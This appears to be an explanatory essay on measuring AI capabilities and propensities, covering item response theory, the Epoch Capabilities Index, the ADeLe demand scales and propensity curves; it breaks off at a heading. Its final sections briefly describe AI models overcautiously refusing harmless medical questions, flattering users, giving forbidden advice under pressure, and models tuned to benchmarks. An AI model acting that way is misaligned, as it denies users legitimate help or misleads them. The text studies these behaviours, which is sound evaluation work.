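Once an evaluator has good estimates of the items' difficulties, they can measure another system with far fewer items. An item's information about ability is *a*²P(1 − P), where P is the system's chance of passing it. With a slope *a* of 1, this is 0.25 for an item that the system has an even chance of passing, and about 0.02 for one that it passes 98% of the time. The standard error of the estimated ability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. So 25 of the even-chance items give a standard error of 0.4, and an evaluator would need about 320 of the easy items to get the same standard error.

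In adaptive testing, a program starts with an item of medium difficulty, updates its estimate of the system's ability after each answer, and then picks the item that is most informative at the new estimate. It stops when the estimate's standard error is small enough.

An evaluator can also pick one short set of items for every model. Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues did this in *metabench* (2025), using the results of more than 5,000 language models to select less than 3% of the items in six popular benchmarks. From a model's answers to the selected items, they could reconstruct its score on each full benchmark with a typical error of about 1.2 percentage points, and its average over all six with an error of about 0.6. That is accurate enough to track a model during training, but not to separate two models that are half a point apart. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) chose items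 adaptively and reported more valid and less variable results on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, with one-fiftieth of the usual number of items.

These savings depend on item difficulties estimated from earlier systems holding for new ones. If a new model has seen some of the items in training, a handful of memorised answers will distort a 30-item test much more than a 10,000-item one. An adaptive test also needs items near the system's level, and there may be very few of these for the strongest models.

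### What a general factor shows

The Rasch and two-parameter models both give each system a single ability. Factor analysis, an older method from psychology, helps to check whether one is enough. It starts from the correlations between benchmarks across many systems, and in its simplest form it treats each score (rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1) as

*x* = λ*g* + *e*

where *g* is the system's value on a general factor, λ is the benchmark's loading on that factor, and *e* is whatever is peculiar to the benchmark. If this is right, the correlation between any two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Benchmarks with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 should have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The analyst works in the other direction, from the correlations to the loadings. If two coding benchmarks with loadings of 0.7 had a correlation of 0.8 instead of the expected 0.49, they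 would share something beyond the general factor, and the analyst would probably add a second one.

The metabench study found a single factor behind its six benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.94 between that factor and the total score. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed results from 29 language models on 27 tasks and found that three factors fitted better than one. They interpreted these factors as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The two studies used different models and tasks, and the number of factors can depend on both.

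A strong general factor means a system that does well on some of the benchmarks will probably do well on the rest. This makes the factor useful for prediction and is why a single index can work. The factor doesn't establish that the systems have one underlying ability, since the network view can explain the same correlations.

The factor may also depend heavily on which systems are included. Suppose coding and image skills are unrelated among models released in the same year, but both improve every year, and the variance between years is four times the variance within a year. The correlation between the two skills across all the models is then 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. An analyst would find a large general factor, but it would not help a customer choose among this year's models.

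### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The main current application of these methods is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the original version in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the table is blank. Each column is a whole benchmark instead of a single item, so the two-parameter formula predicts a percentage score instead of a pass.

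Ho and colleagues estimated each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope by minimising the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. They used no information about release dates or computing power. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old benchmark of ambiguous pronouns, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and the June 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81.

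The published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a difference of 0.84 on the old scale becomes 20 points. On the old scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 and OpenAI's o3 had 2.51, so o3's score converts to 130 + 20 × (2.51 − 1.81) / 0.84, or about 146.7. One of Epoch AI's tables lists it as 146.76.

The index now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. In November 2026 Epoch replaced least squares with a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because scores near the extremes contain little information about its capability.

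A benchmark's usefulness depends heavily on its slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both with a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model has to gain about 35 points on the index for its expected score to rise from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the same rise takes only 13 points. This makes ARC-AGI better at separating models with abilities near 145.4, while WeirdML covers a wider range of abilities.

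Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the latest record of 174, up from the previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. They estimate a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities allow for noise in the scores but depend on the assumption that the benchmarks have a single capability in common.

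Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false but adopt it for simplicity. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula accounts for 81% of the variance on average, and its errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google train their models for different things.

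Epoch also publishes indices for single fields, scaled so that a model scoring 170 in mathematics does as well there as a model with a general score of 170 would be expected to. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch's Jaeho Lee gives Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 in software engineering, so a software company choosing between the two by the general index would have picked Astra, which scored lower in software engineering.

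Many of the scores in the data come from outside Epoch AI and from different harnesses, so a row may mix results for several subjects. Developers may also publish only their best results, a bias Epoch AI tries to reduce by running its own tests and collecting independent leaderboards. Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models may be tuned to benchmarks more aggressively than proprietary ones, which would make them look closer to the leading proprietary models than they are.

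### How far the values move

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a model's estimate can change even if nobody has retested the model, because one calculation covers all the data. The estimate for o3 rose only slightly, from 146.76 to 147.06 in a later table from Epoch AI. Astra's rose from 166 in Lee's analysis to 169 in November. The change of method probably explains only part of that three-point rise, since it moved the estimates for models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average.

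Three points corresponds to roughly 11 weeks of progress, because the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In June, ProPakistani reported a new record of 161 for Claude Fable 5, one point above GPT-5.5 Pro. November's 174 is 13 points higher, but some of that five-month rise may come from re-estimation, so comparisons are safer within one edition.

A model's score can also change because of the two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If new data widened the underlying gap between them by 5%, Epoch would still set that gap at 20 points, so every other gap would shrink. A model at 170 would drop to 130 + 40 / 1.05, or about 168, although its own results had not changed.

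Very high scores also cause problems. The Bayesian method can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch replaces it with 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on this choice. For example, at ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% taken alone implies a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% implies only 22. A model's other scores will pull the estimate back, but a model with nearly perfect scores on many benchmarks has few others.

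### Is the reasoning circular?

Voudouris and colleagues think that item response theory, as most AI evaluators use it, doesn't measure capabilities, because it infers an item's difficulty only from systems' failures on it. Two items can have the same difficulty but require entirely different skills. And because the fitted difficulties aren't tied to any feature of the items, nobody can use them to write a new item of a chosen difficulty.

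Their second complaint is that a system's estimated ability depends on which other systems are tested. If evaluators add stronger systems to the table or remove weak ones, the estimates for the rest change, even though those systems are exactly as capable as before.

A fitted scale can be tested and found wrong. A table of 100 systems and 1,000 items contains 100,000 results, and the Rasch model has to fit them with about 1,100 parameters. An evaluator can hide some of the results, fit the model to the rest and check how well it predicts the hidden ones. The scale can also predict things outside the table. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with both measures to fit a line relating capability to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and kept the others for validation. The line accounted for 85% of the variance, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough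 data.

But successful predictions don't identify a cause, so the objection holds against using fitted difficulties to explain results, though it is much weaker against using them to forecast.

### When the choice of systems matters

On the population, defenders of the Rasch model have a precise reply. Take two systems with abilities θ₁ and θ₂, and consider only the occasions when exactly one of them passes an item. The odds that it was the first system are

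e^(θ₁ − *b*) / e^(θ₂ − *b*) = e^(θ₁ − θ₂)

In Rasch's model, when exactly one of two systems passes an item, the odds that it was the more able system don't depend on the item's difficulty. If the systems' abilities are 1 and 0, those odds are 2.7 to 1 whether the item is easy or hard. Likewise, when a system passes exactly one of two items, the odds of which one it passed depend on the items' difficulties and not on the system's ability. Rasch called this property specific objectivity.

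If the Rasch model is true and the scale's zero is the average ability, adding systems should move only the zero, apart from random error. Suppose three systems have abilities of −1, 0 and 1. Adding a system at 4 raises the average by 1, so the four values become −2, −1, 0 and 3. The first three values are lower, but the gaps between them are the same. An evaluator can avoid this shift by setting the zero at the difficulty of a particular item.

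The reply fails if the model doesn't fit. Imagine that model X has taken only a coding benchmark and model Y only an image benchmark, and both scored 50%. To compare them, the evaluator needs other models that took both benchmarks, and the result depends on which ones are available:

| Models that took both | Coding score | Image score | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a developer strong in coding | 73% | 50% | Images are harder by 1, so Y is ahead of X by 1 |
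| From a developer strong in images | 50% | 73% | Coding is harder by 1, so X is ahead of Y by 1 |

X and Y swap places even though neither has taken another test. This couldn't happen with a single ability, because every model would show the same gap between the benchmarks. The Epoch index could have this problem, since its table is mostly blank and its misses differ by developer. One could estimate the size of the effect by leaving out one developer's models at a time and refitting.

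Estimates are less reliable when the population of systems is small and its members are closely related. If 25 independent systems each have an even chance of passing an item, the standard error of its difficulty is about 0.4. If the 25 are instead variants of five models, and the variants of each model nearly always pass and fail together, the true standard error is about 0.9, but the usual formula still gives 0.4. Voudouris and colleagues mention small, highly correlated populations as a particular risk in AI.

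### Tying difficulty to the task

Voudouris and colleagues object to some forms of item response theory, but they accept it where a theory predicts how difficult the items will be, as in some research on human memory. For example, people who have to remember a list while processing distracting items do worse if the distractors are the list items in a different order, and psychologists can explain why. Voudouris and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that the linear logistic test model can extend to items nobody has tried.

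That model, which the psychologist Gerhard Fischer developed in the 1970s, replaces each free difficulty with a sum over features of the item:

*b* = *c* + η₁*q*₁ + η₂*q*₂ + …

Each *q* is the amount of a feature, each η is that feature's weight, and *c* is a constant. For arithmetic problems, a fit might give *b* = −3 + 0.5 × (steps) + 0.8 × (carries). A problem with four steps and two carries has a difficulty of 0.6, and a system with ability 1 has a 60% chance of solving it. A new problem with eight steps and three carries has a difficulty of 3.4, so the same system's predicted chance is 8%, even though no system has attempted the problem yet. Truong and Koyejo cover a related approach, in which a statistical model learns to predict an item's parameters from its external features.

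This mostly answers the objection of circularity, because steps and carries are defined independently of the results. But the weights are still estimated from the results of the systems in the table. If developers give their next models a calculator, carries may stop mattering, and the weight of 0.8 would then overstate how hard long sums are for those models. The features may also leave out much of what makes items hard. An evaluator can check this by estimating each item's difficulty without using the features, then comparing these estimates with the difficulties the features predict. A correlation of 0.6 would mean that steps and carries account for only 36% of the variation in difficulty.

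## Measuring ability against demands fixed in advance

The linear logistic test model relates an item's difficulty to its features, but estimates the weights of those features from the results of many systems. Zhou and colleagues instead define levels of demand in advance, rate every item against them, and estimate each model's ability from that model's results alone. They call their collection of rated items ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, uses the name for the whole method in its summary, *ADeLe*. The preprint appeared in March 2025 and the final version in *Nature* in April 2026.

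The main experiment tested 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Each item has a rating on each of 18 scales, for a total of 289,944 ratings.

### The scales

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Elemental capabilities (11) | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
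| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences; everyday life; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities |
| Extraneous demands (2) | Atypicality; volume |

The last two scales rate features that make an item harder without requiring more of any capability. Atypicality is how unlikely the item, or something like it, is to have appeared in textbooks or on the internet. A model may have memorised the answer to an item with low atypicality. Volume depends on how long a competent person would need. Ten easy additions marked as one question are harder to get right than a single addition, but they require no more quantitative reasoning. A separate rating from 0 to 100 records how hard the answer is to guess, so a question with four equally plausible options gets 75.

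Each of the 18 scales has a rubric that describes levels 0 to 5+ and gives three example items for each level. One item in the paper is the Sally–Anne test, in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. This item may need level 4 in modelling other minds and level 0 in quantitative reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues want a level to mean the same thing on every scale. For the knowledge scales, they started with stages of education, from elementary school at level 1 to graduate study at level 5. They estimated from statistics on how many people reach each stage that roughly one person in 10^(*l* − 1) can answer an item of level *l*, and they extended this to the other scales as a rule of thumb.

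Formally, an item's level is the lowest *l* for which a random sample of 10^*l* people would contain at least one correct answer at least 95% of the time. The paper uses the highest *l*, but this must be an error, because a larger sample is always more likely to include someone who knows the answer. With the lowest *l*, between about 0.3% and 3% of people can answer a level-3 item.

### From ratings to an ability

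The procedure for one model and one scale is as follows.

1. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, rates every item on all 18 scales, with the rubrics in its prompt.
2. The model under test answers the items, and two language models mark the answers.
3. The evaluator sets aside every item that has a higher demand on any other scale.
4. The evaluator calculates the success rate at each level from the remaining items.
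5. A logistic curve fitted to those rates gives the ability, which is roughly the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

Step 3 is meant to stop other demands from causing the failures. Zhou and colleagues give the example of three items that all need level 2 of identifying relevant information. The step keeps the first, which has no demand above 2. It removes the second, which has demands of 3 on other scales, and the third, which needs level 5 knowledge of applied sciences. For Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and the natural sciences, this step left the 3,785 items that gave the ability of 4.3 described earlier.

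However, an item stays in if another of its demands equals the one under study. Suppose a model has an even chance of meeting a level-4 demand on each of two scales, and those chances are independent. It will succeed on half the items that make only one of these demands and on a quarter of those that make both. If the two kinds of item are equally common, its success rate at level 4 is 37.5%, so the fitted ability will be below 4. So although the estimate doesn't depend on other AI systems, it depends partly on which demands tend to occur together in the chosen items. The supplement to the *Nature* paper acknowledges that this dependence may lead to poor calibration.

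Zhou and colleagues also fit the curve to an unobserved point, an anchor that sets success at 0% at an imaginary level 20 and carries half of the total weight. This probably makes little difference to Llama's natural-science curve, since a curve that crosses 50% at 4.3 is usually close to zero long before level 20. The anchor matters more when success hardly falls over the levels tested. Suppose a model's success rate declines evenly from 80% at level 1 to 70% at level 5. A logistic curve fitted to those five rates crosses 50% at about level 11, but a least-squares fit that includes the anchor crosses at about level 7. It is reasonable to assume that success eventually reaches zero, but this model's ability score would depend heavily on the choice of level 20.

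Ability estimates above 5 are extrapolations. The rubrics put everything from level 5 upwards into one category, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their collection has very few good items in that category.

The supplement defines ability as the area under the curve from level 0 upwards, which is almost the same as the 50% point for a capable model. This definition avoids negative abilities, which would make no sense on a scale with a true zero, but it makes the abilities of weak models harder to interpret. For example, a model with a slope of 0.5 might succeed on only 38% of items even at level 0. Its curve would cross 50% at level −1, but the area under the curve gives an ability of about 0.95. This model therefore doesn't succeed half the time at the level of its ability, as the usual reading implies.

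### How well raters agree

Five of the researchers checked GPT-4o's ratings on 900 items, 50 for each scale. Three of them rated each item independently, then met to discuss any item where their ratings differed by two levels or more. They measured agreement with the index *r*_WG, which compares the spread of the ratings with the spread expected if people rated at random. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers usually consider anything above 0.7 good.

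The agreement index averaged 0.83 among the human raters before the meeting and 0.86 between their final consensus and GPT-4o. The lowest values for any scale were 0.70 and 0.75, respectively. These are good results by the usual standard, but the index compares agreement with random ratings on six levels, which are easy to beat. For two ratings, an index of 0.86 corresponds to a typical gap of roughly 0.9 of a level.

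Random errors of that size largely average out over thousands of items, though they flatten the curve. A consistent bias remains however many items there are, so if GPT-4o rated every item in one field a level too high, every model's estimated ability in that field would also be about a level too high.

Some disagreements were about where one scale ends and another begins. The human consensus was that a multiple-choice question about the results of fertilisation needed no knowledge of applied sciences, whereas GPT-4o rated it at level 4 for that knowledge. Other disagreements occurred because the human raters lacked the expertise to judge the hardest items, misread a term or got tired. Rating 50 items on a single scale took them 30 to 60 minutes.

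GPT-4o rated the demands, helped to filter out bad items, marked answers alongside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was one of the 15 models tested. Its successes were also the easiest to predict. To check whether this was because it had rated the demands, Zhou and colleagues repeated the ratings with DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama model. GPT-4o was still the most predictable, so its familiarity with its own ratings is not the main reason.

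Changing the rater doesn't undo the filtering, which removed about 12% of the items because the two graders did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o had answered them correctly. GPT-4o's results may therefore be unusually clean on the remaining items. The researchers checked 100 marked answers by hand and found that 98 had the right mark, so marking errors are probably not a large problem in what remains.

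### What benchmarks test

Researchers can use the ratings to examine a benchmark before testing any model on it. Zhou and colleagues count a benchmark as sensitive to a capability if the demand for it averages at least 2 and has a standard deviation of at least 1, so that there are both easier and harder items. They count it as specific if every demand it isn't meant to measure averages below 2. None of the 20 benchmarks met both criteria.

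| Benchmark | What its creators say it measures | Demands to which it is sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Knowledge of applied and social sciences |
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation | Attention and scanning |
| TimeQA | Reasoning about the order of events | Everyday knowledge |
| OmniMath | Olympiad-level mathematical reasoning | Logical reasoning, abstraction, attention and scanning, identifying relevant information |

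These results are good evidence that a benchmark's name is an unreliable guide to its content. The finding that none of the benchmarks passes is less informative, because the thresholds are quite strict and could have been set differently. A benchmark containing only level-4 algebra problems would obviously require quantitative reasoning, but it would count as insensitive to it because its levels don't vary. Such a benchmark would, however, be a poor tool for estimating the ability of a model much weaker or stronger than level 4. Specificity may also be hard to achieve in advanced mathematics, where a problem can hardly require difficult reasoning without also requiring some knowledge of formal sciences.

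The demand profiles help explain why researchers disagree about whether language models can reason. MATH500, a benchmark that developers often cite as evidence of reasoning, mostly requires levels 2 and 3 of logical and quantitative reasoning. A benchmark of six proof problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad requires levels 4 and 5, and only one of the models its creators tested scored above 20%. A model with an ability of about 3.5 would do well on MATH500 and badly on the Olympiad problems, so it is more useful to ask what level of reasoning a model can manage than whether it can reason.

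A small DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters shows the same pattern. It scored 90.5% on the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy half of the olympiad benchmark OlymMATH, and 13.3% on the hard half. Its abilities in quantitative reasoning, logical reasoning and abstraction were 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2, respectively. A typical GSM8K item demands levels of 2, 1 and 0 in these abilities, so one would expect high accuracy.

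The 13.3% score on the hard half is harder to explain. Typical items there demand about level 4 on each of those three scales, slightly below the model's ability on each. With a slope of 1, the model's chances of meeting the three demands separately are about 62%, 57% and 55%. But it has to meet all three at once, and if the chances are independent, the probability of that is about 20%, which is much closer to the actual score. A profile of separate abilities therefore needs a rule for combining them before it can explain results on items that are hard in several ways.

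On the same scales, the 15 models' knowledge depended mostly on their size. Reasoning models did better at logical and quantitative reasoning, identifying relevant information, and modelling other minds. The result for modelling other minds is surprising, but Zhou and colleagues caution that it rests on only about 300 items. The reasoning models could also write up to 16,384 tokens, compared with 2,000 for the others, so part of their advantage may come from the higher limit.

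### Predicting success on new items

To test whether demand levels predict behaviour, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate forecaster for each of the 15 models. Each is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It uses an item's 18 demand levels and guessability rating to estimate the probability that the model will succeed. They compared these forecasters with two kinds that use the text of the question instead. One is a random forest that takes an average of numerical representations of the words. The other is a Llama model with eight billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success.

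The researchers ran three versions of the test. In the first, the forecasters had trained on other items from the same tasks. In the second, the researchers held back whole tasks from training, and in the third, whole benchmarks. The table gives the AUROC followed by the calibration error (ECE), both averaged over the 15 models, with more weight given to the more accurate ones.

| Items to predict | Demand levels | Averaged words | Fine-tuned Llama |
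|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 / 0.01 | 0.81 / 0.03 | 0.84 / 0.04 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 / 0.02 | 0.74 / 0.05 | 0.79 / 0.08 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 / 0.04 | Larger fall | Larger fall |

The *Nature* version confirms the preprint's figures for the demand levels. On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama separates successes from failures as well as the demand levels do, but its probabilities are less accurate. The demand levels have a clearer advantage on new tasks. Training a predictor on them took about four seconds per model on a laptop processor, while fine-tuning Llama took roughly 300 hours on a graphics processor. These times exclude rating the items, which the researchers had to do only once for all 15 models.

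Zhou and colleagues also tried simpler sets of inputs, and these show where the predictive power comes from. The figures are again average AUROCs.

| Inputs to the forecaster | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 demands and guessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Six of the most informative ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Everything except atypicality, volume and guessability | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
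| Only atypicality, volume and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One overall difficulty rating from GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

For the last row, GPT-4o rated the difficulty of each question from 1 to 5. (The supplement appears to have swapped the captions for new tasks and new benchmarks in this comparison, so the table follows the ADeLe scores quoted in those captions.) The full set of demands beats this crude rating by 0.11 on familiar tasks but only by 0.05 on new benchmarks. On unfamiliar material, much of what the detailed ratings capture seems to be general difficulty, and six of them do nearly as well as all 19. The other scales might be more informative with a different collection of items, and an evaluator may need them to explain a failure.

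These averages combine very different results for individual models. With DeepSeek-V3's ratings, the AUROC for GPT-4o fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.80 on new benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model and the most accurate of the 15, it fell from 0.84 to 0.67, about the same as the AUROC from GPT-4o's single difficulty rating. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard items and to benchmarks covering different regions of the demand space. If they are right, a better collection of items would help, but on the present evidence the method is weakest at predicting reasoning models, which are what developers now mostly build.

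None of these forecasts use the model's ability scores. The random forest learns from the model's past successes and failures which combinations of demands make it likely to fail. To find out how much the ability scores can predict by themselves, Zhou and colleagues wrote a formula that needs no training. For each scale, it converts ability minus demand into a probability with the standard logistic curve, then takes a kind of average of the 18 probabilities and a term for guessing. The best version of the formula had an AUROC of 0.76 and a calibration error of 0.11 on the ADeLe items, compared with 0.84 and 0.01 for the forest.

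That is only slightly better discrimination than a forecaster gets from the single difficulty rating, and much worse calibration. An average also handles the OlymMATH problem badly, because several demands near the limit of a model's ability should reduce its chance of success much more than one does. The prediction experiments therefore support the demand levels more strongly than they support the ability profiles. A profile is still easier to interpret than a forest, and a better rule for combining abilities might narrow the gap.

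### Whether the ratio scale is earned

Zhou and colleagues say that their levels form a ratio scale, so an item at level 6 makes twice the demand of one at level 3. Level 0 has a natural meaning, since an item can require no quantitative reasoning, but the definitions of the other levels don't support ratios.

A careful calibration on people could at best justify an interval scale, because the ratio between two levels depends on how the levels are defined. Under the formal definition, levels 2 and 4 correspond to samples of 100 and 10,000 people, so the exponents are 2 and 4 and the second level looks like twice the first. Under the rule of thumb, the same levels correspond to one person in 10 and one person in 1,000, so the exponents are 1 and 3 and the second looks like three times the first. The 95% requirement in the formal definition is also arbitrary. If it were 50%, a smaller sample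 would be enough, and any fairly hard item would drop by about 0.64 of a level. Levels 2 and 4 would become 1.36 and 3.36, a ratio of about 2.5. The gap between the two items is 2 in every version.

They also say that, on the response curve, doubling the demand halves the log-odds of success, but the logistic curve they fit doesn't have that property. With an ability of 4.3 and a slope of 1, doubling the demand from level 2 to level 4 lowers the log-odds from 2.3 to 0.3, a fall of almost 90%.

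Zhou and colleagues have not yet done the calibration on people, which they leave to future work. They point out that researchers commonly treat ordered ratings with five or more levels as interval or ratio data, but Michell objected to that practice. Until someone tests how many people can answer items at each level, it is safest to assume that the levels only put items in order on each scale. It is also uncertain whether level 4 in modelling other minds is as demanding as level 4 in the natural sciences, because the educational statistics apply only to the knowledge scales.

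Many uses of ADeLe require only that the levels be in the right order. An evaluator can find the level at which a model starts to fail, or show that a benchmark has no hard items, without knowing how far apart the levels are. The random forest doesn't need equal intervals either, since its trees only split items above and below a given level. But the claim that larger models bring diminishing returns depends on equal intervals. In both families where the researchers could compare sizes, abilities rose only slightly from the second-largest model to the largest. If the upper levels are further apart than the lower ones, the same results could reflect steady improvement.

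### Extending the scales to stronger models

The most accurate model in the study, the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1, already succeeded on 84% of the items, so a current model would probably fail too few of them to give a reliable curve on many scales. Unlike with a fixed benchmark, evaluators can add new, harder items and rate them with the same rubrics, without changing the ratings of the old ones. They would first have to divide the 5+ category into levels. By the rule of thumb, only about one person in 100,000 can answer a level-6 item, so it will be hard to find people who can check a language model's ratings at that level.

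Running a large collection on each new model takes a lot of computation, especially if the model reasons at length. Zhou and colleagues therefore made a smaller version, ADeLe-Light, by removing most of the items whose demands closely resembled those of others. It has 6,179 items and gives similar ability profiles to the full version. *Scales++* (2025) uses cognitive demands to select small subsets of benchmarks. Unlike metabench, it doesn't need earlier models' results to choose the items, so an evaluator can use it on a benchmark that no model has been run on yet.

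The forum post *recent progress on the science of evaluations* is by a secondary author on the ADeLe paper, who acknowledges a likely bias in its favour and is most enthusiastic about extending the approach to propensities. That would require rubrics for the features of a situation that encourage or discourage a behaviour. The team that developed ADeLe ran all the experiments on it described here, including the comparisons with other raters. An independent group could test the method by having new people rate the items and checking whether the estimated abilities of the same 15 models stay the same.

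## Measuring what a system tends to do

A model can have the knowledge and reasoning that a question requires and still answer badly, because it guesses when it should admit ignorance or refuses when it should help. ADeLe's scales don't measure these tendencies, which depend more on a situation's incentives than on its demands. Evaluators usually report a tendency as a rate, such as the share of prompts on which a model flattered the user or gave dangerous instructions.

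### What a rate leaves out

A rate of bad behaviour depends on who chose the prompts. Suppose two models give forbidden advice at these rates, depending on how hard the user presses for it:

| | No pressure | Some pressure | Strong pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 10% | 60% |
| Model B | 20% | 24% | 28% |

A red team (people who try to provoke bad behaviour) might apply no pressure in 10% of its prompts, mild pressure in 30% and strong pressure in 60%. Model A would then give forbidden advice on 39% of the prompts and model B on 26%. If ordinary users apply no pressure in 90% of their prompts, mild pressure in 9% and strong pressure in 1%, A would give forbidden advice on 3% of them and B on 20%. A therefore has the higher rate with the red team and the lower rate with ordinary users. Neither pair of rates shows that pressure has a large effect on A and a small one on B.

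Voudouris and colleagues accept that red-teaming finds possible failures but deny that it measures a propensity. Red-teaming samples a small set of situations that people picked because they expected trouble. The results therefore can't distinguish a model that misbehaves only under contrived provocation from one that misbehaves routinely.

One proposal is to plot a model's behaviour as a response curve against incentives. In the example given, honesty under pressure, the evaluator varies features such as the user's apparent vulnerability and counts how often the model gives procedural advice that it isn't allowed to give. This behaviour seems closer to compliance than to honesty, because a model can give forbidden advice honestly. Choosing the right behaviour to count is therefore part of the problem.

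A low rate can also come from a lack of capability. A model that can't write working malware will never produce any, even if it is inclined to, and its rate may jump when the developer improves its coding ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* lists this confusion of propensity with capability among the faults of aggregate rates.

### Too little and too much

Increasing a propensity can make a system less likely to succeed, whereas increasing a capability never does. A medical chatbot with too little caution recommends doses that it should leave to a doctor, while one with too much refuses to explain what paracetamol is for. Voudouris and colleagues note that too much honesty, like too little, can be unsafe in some tasks.

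*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* illustrates the problem using a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is the best. Subjects can fail by being reckless and choosing the 1% chance, or by being overcautious and choosing the certain $10, so no single level of demand can describe this item.

The paper therefore gives each item an interval of propensity levels that lead to success. On its scale of risk aversion, negative levels mean seeking risk and positive levels mean avoiding it, and the interval for this item runs from −3 to 1. Write σ(*x*) for the logistic function 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), *l* and *u* for the lower and upper bounds, and θ for the subject's propensity. The probability of success is

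P(success) = *A* · σ(*a*′(θ − *l*)) · σ(*a*′(*u* − θ))

The first logistic curve rises as θ passes the lower bound and the second falls as θ passes the upper one, so their product is a hill. The other two quantities depend on the half-width of the interval, *r* = (*u* − *l*) / 2, and on a basic slope *a*:

*a*′ = *a* + e^(1/*r*) − 1

*A* = 1 / σ(*a*′*r*)²

For the item with bounds −3 and 1 and a slope of 1, *r* is 2, *a*′ is about 1.65 and *A* is about 1.075. A subject at level 1 has a chance of 1.075 × 0.999 × 0.5, or about 0.54. At level 3 the chance is 1.075 × 1.000 × 0.036, or about 0.04.

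| Propensity θ | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(success) | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

The normalisation stops the peak of the hill from depending on the width of the interval and keeps the chance of success at the bounds near 50%. Without it, the product of two curves with slope 1 reaches only 0.78 in the middle of this interval, and only 0.39 in the middle of an interval from 0 to 1. A narrow interval shouldn't lower the best possible result. If a red pot holds $100 and a blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, whereas with $200 in the blue pot only a strong preference does. A subject with no preference should get both right. Dividing by the height of the peak fixes this, but by itself it would raise the chance at each bound of this interval to 0.63, so the formula also makes the curves steeper. With a slope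 of 1, the chance at the bounds then stays between 0.50 and 0.57 for every width, close to the 50% chance on the capability curve when capability equals demand.

The capability curve is a special case. If too much of the attribute can never hurt, the upper bound goes to infinity, and so does *r*. Then e^(1/*r*) approaches 1, so *a*′ approaches *a*. *A* and the second logistic curve both approach 1, which leaves

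P(success) = σ(*a*(θ − *l*))

This is the ordinary response curve with *l* as the demand. If the lower bound goes to minus infinity instead, the curve falls, which suits tendencies that can only do harm.

An item needs both bounds because intervals with the same midpoint can have different widths. Every level leads to success if the propensity is irrelevant to the item, while only level 0 does if the item requires perfect neutrality, yet both intervals are centred on 0. The formula is undefined in the second case because the interval has zero width and the formula would divide by zero.

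### Estimating a propensity

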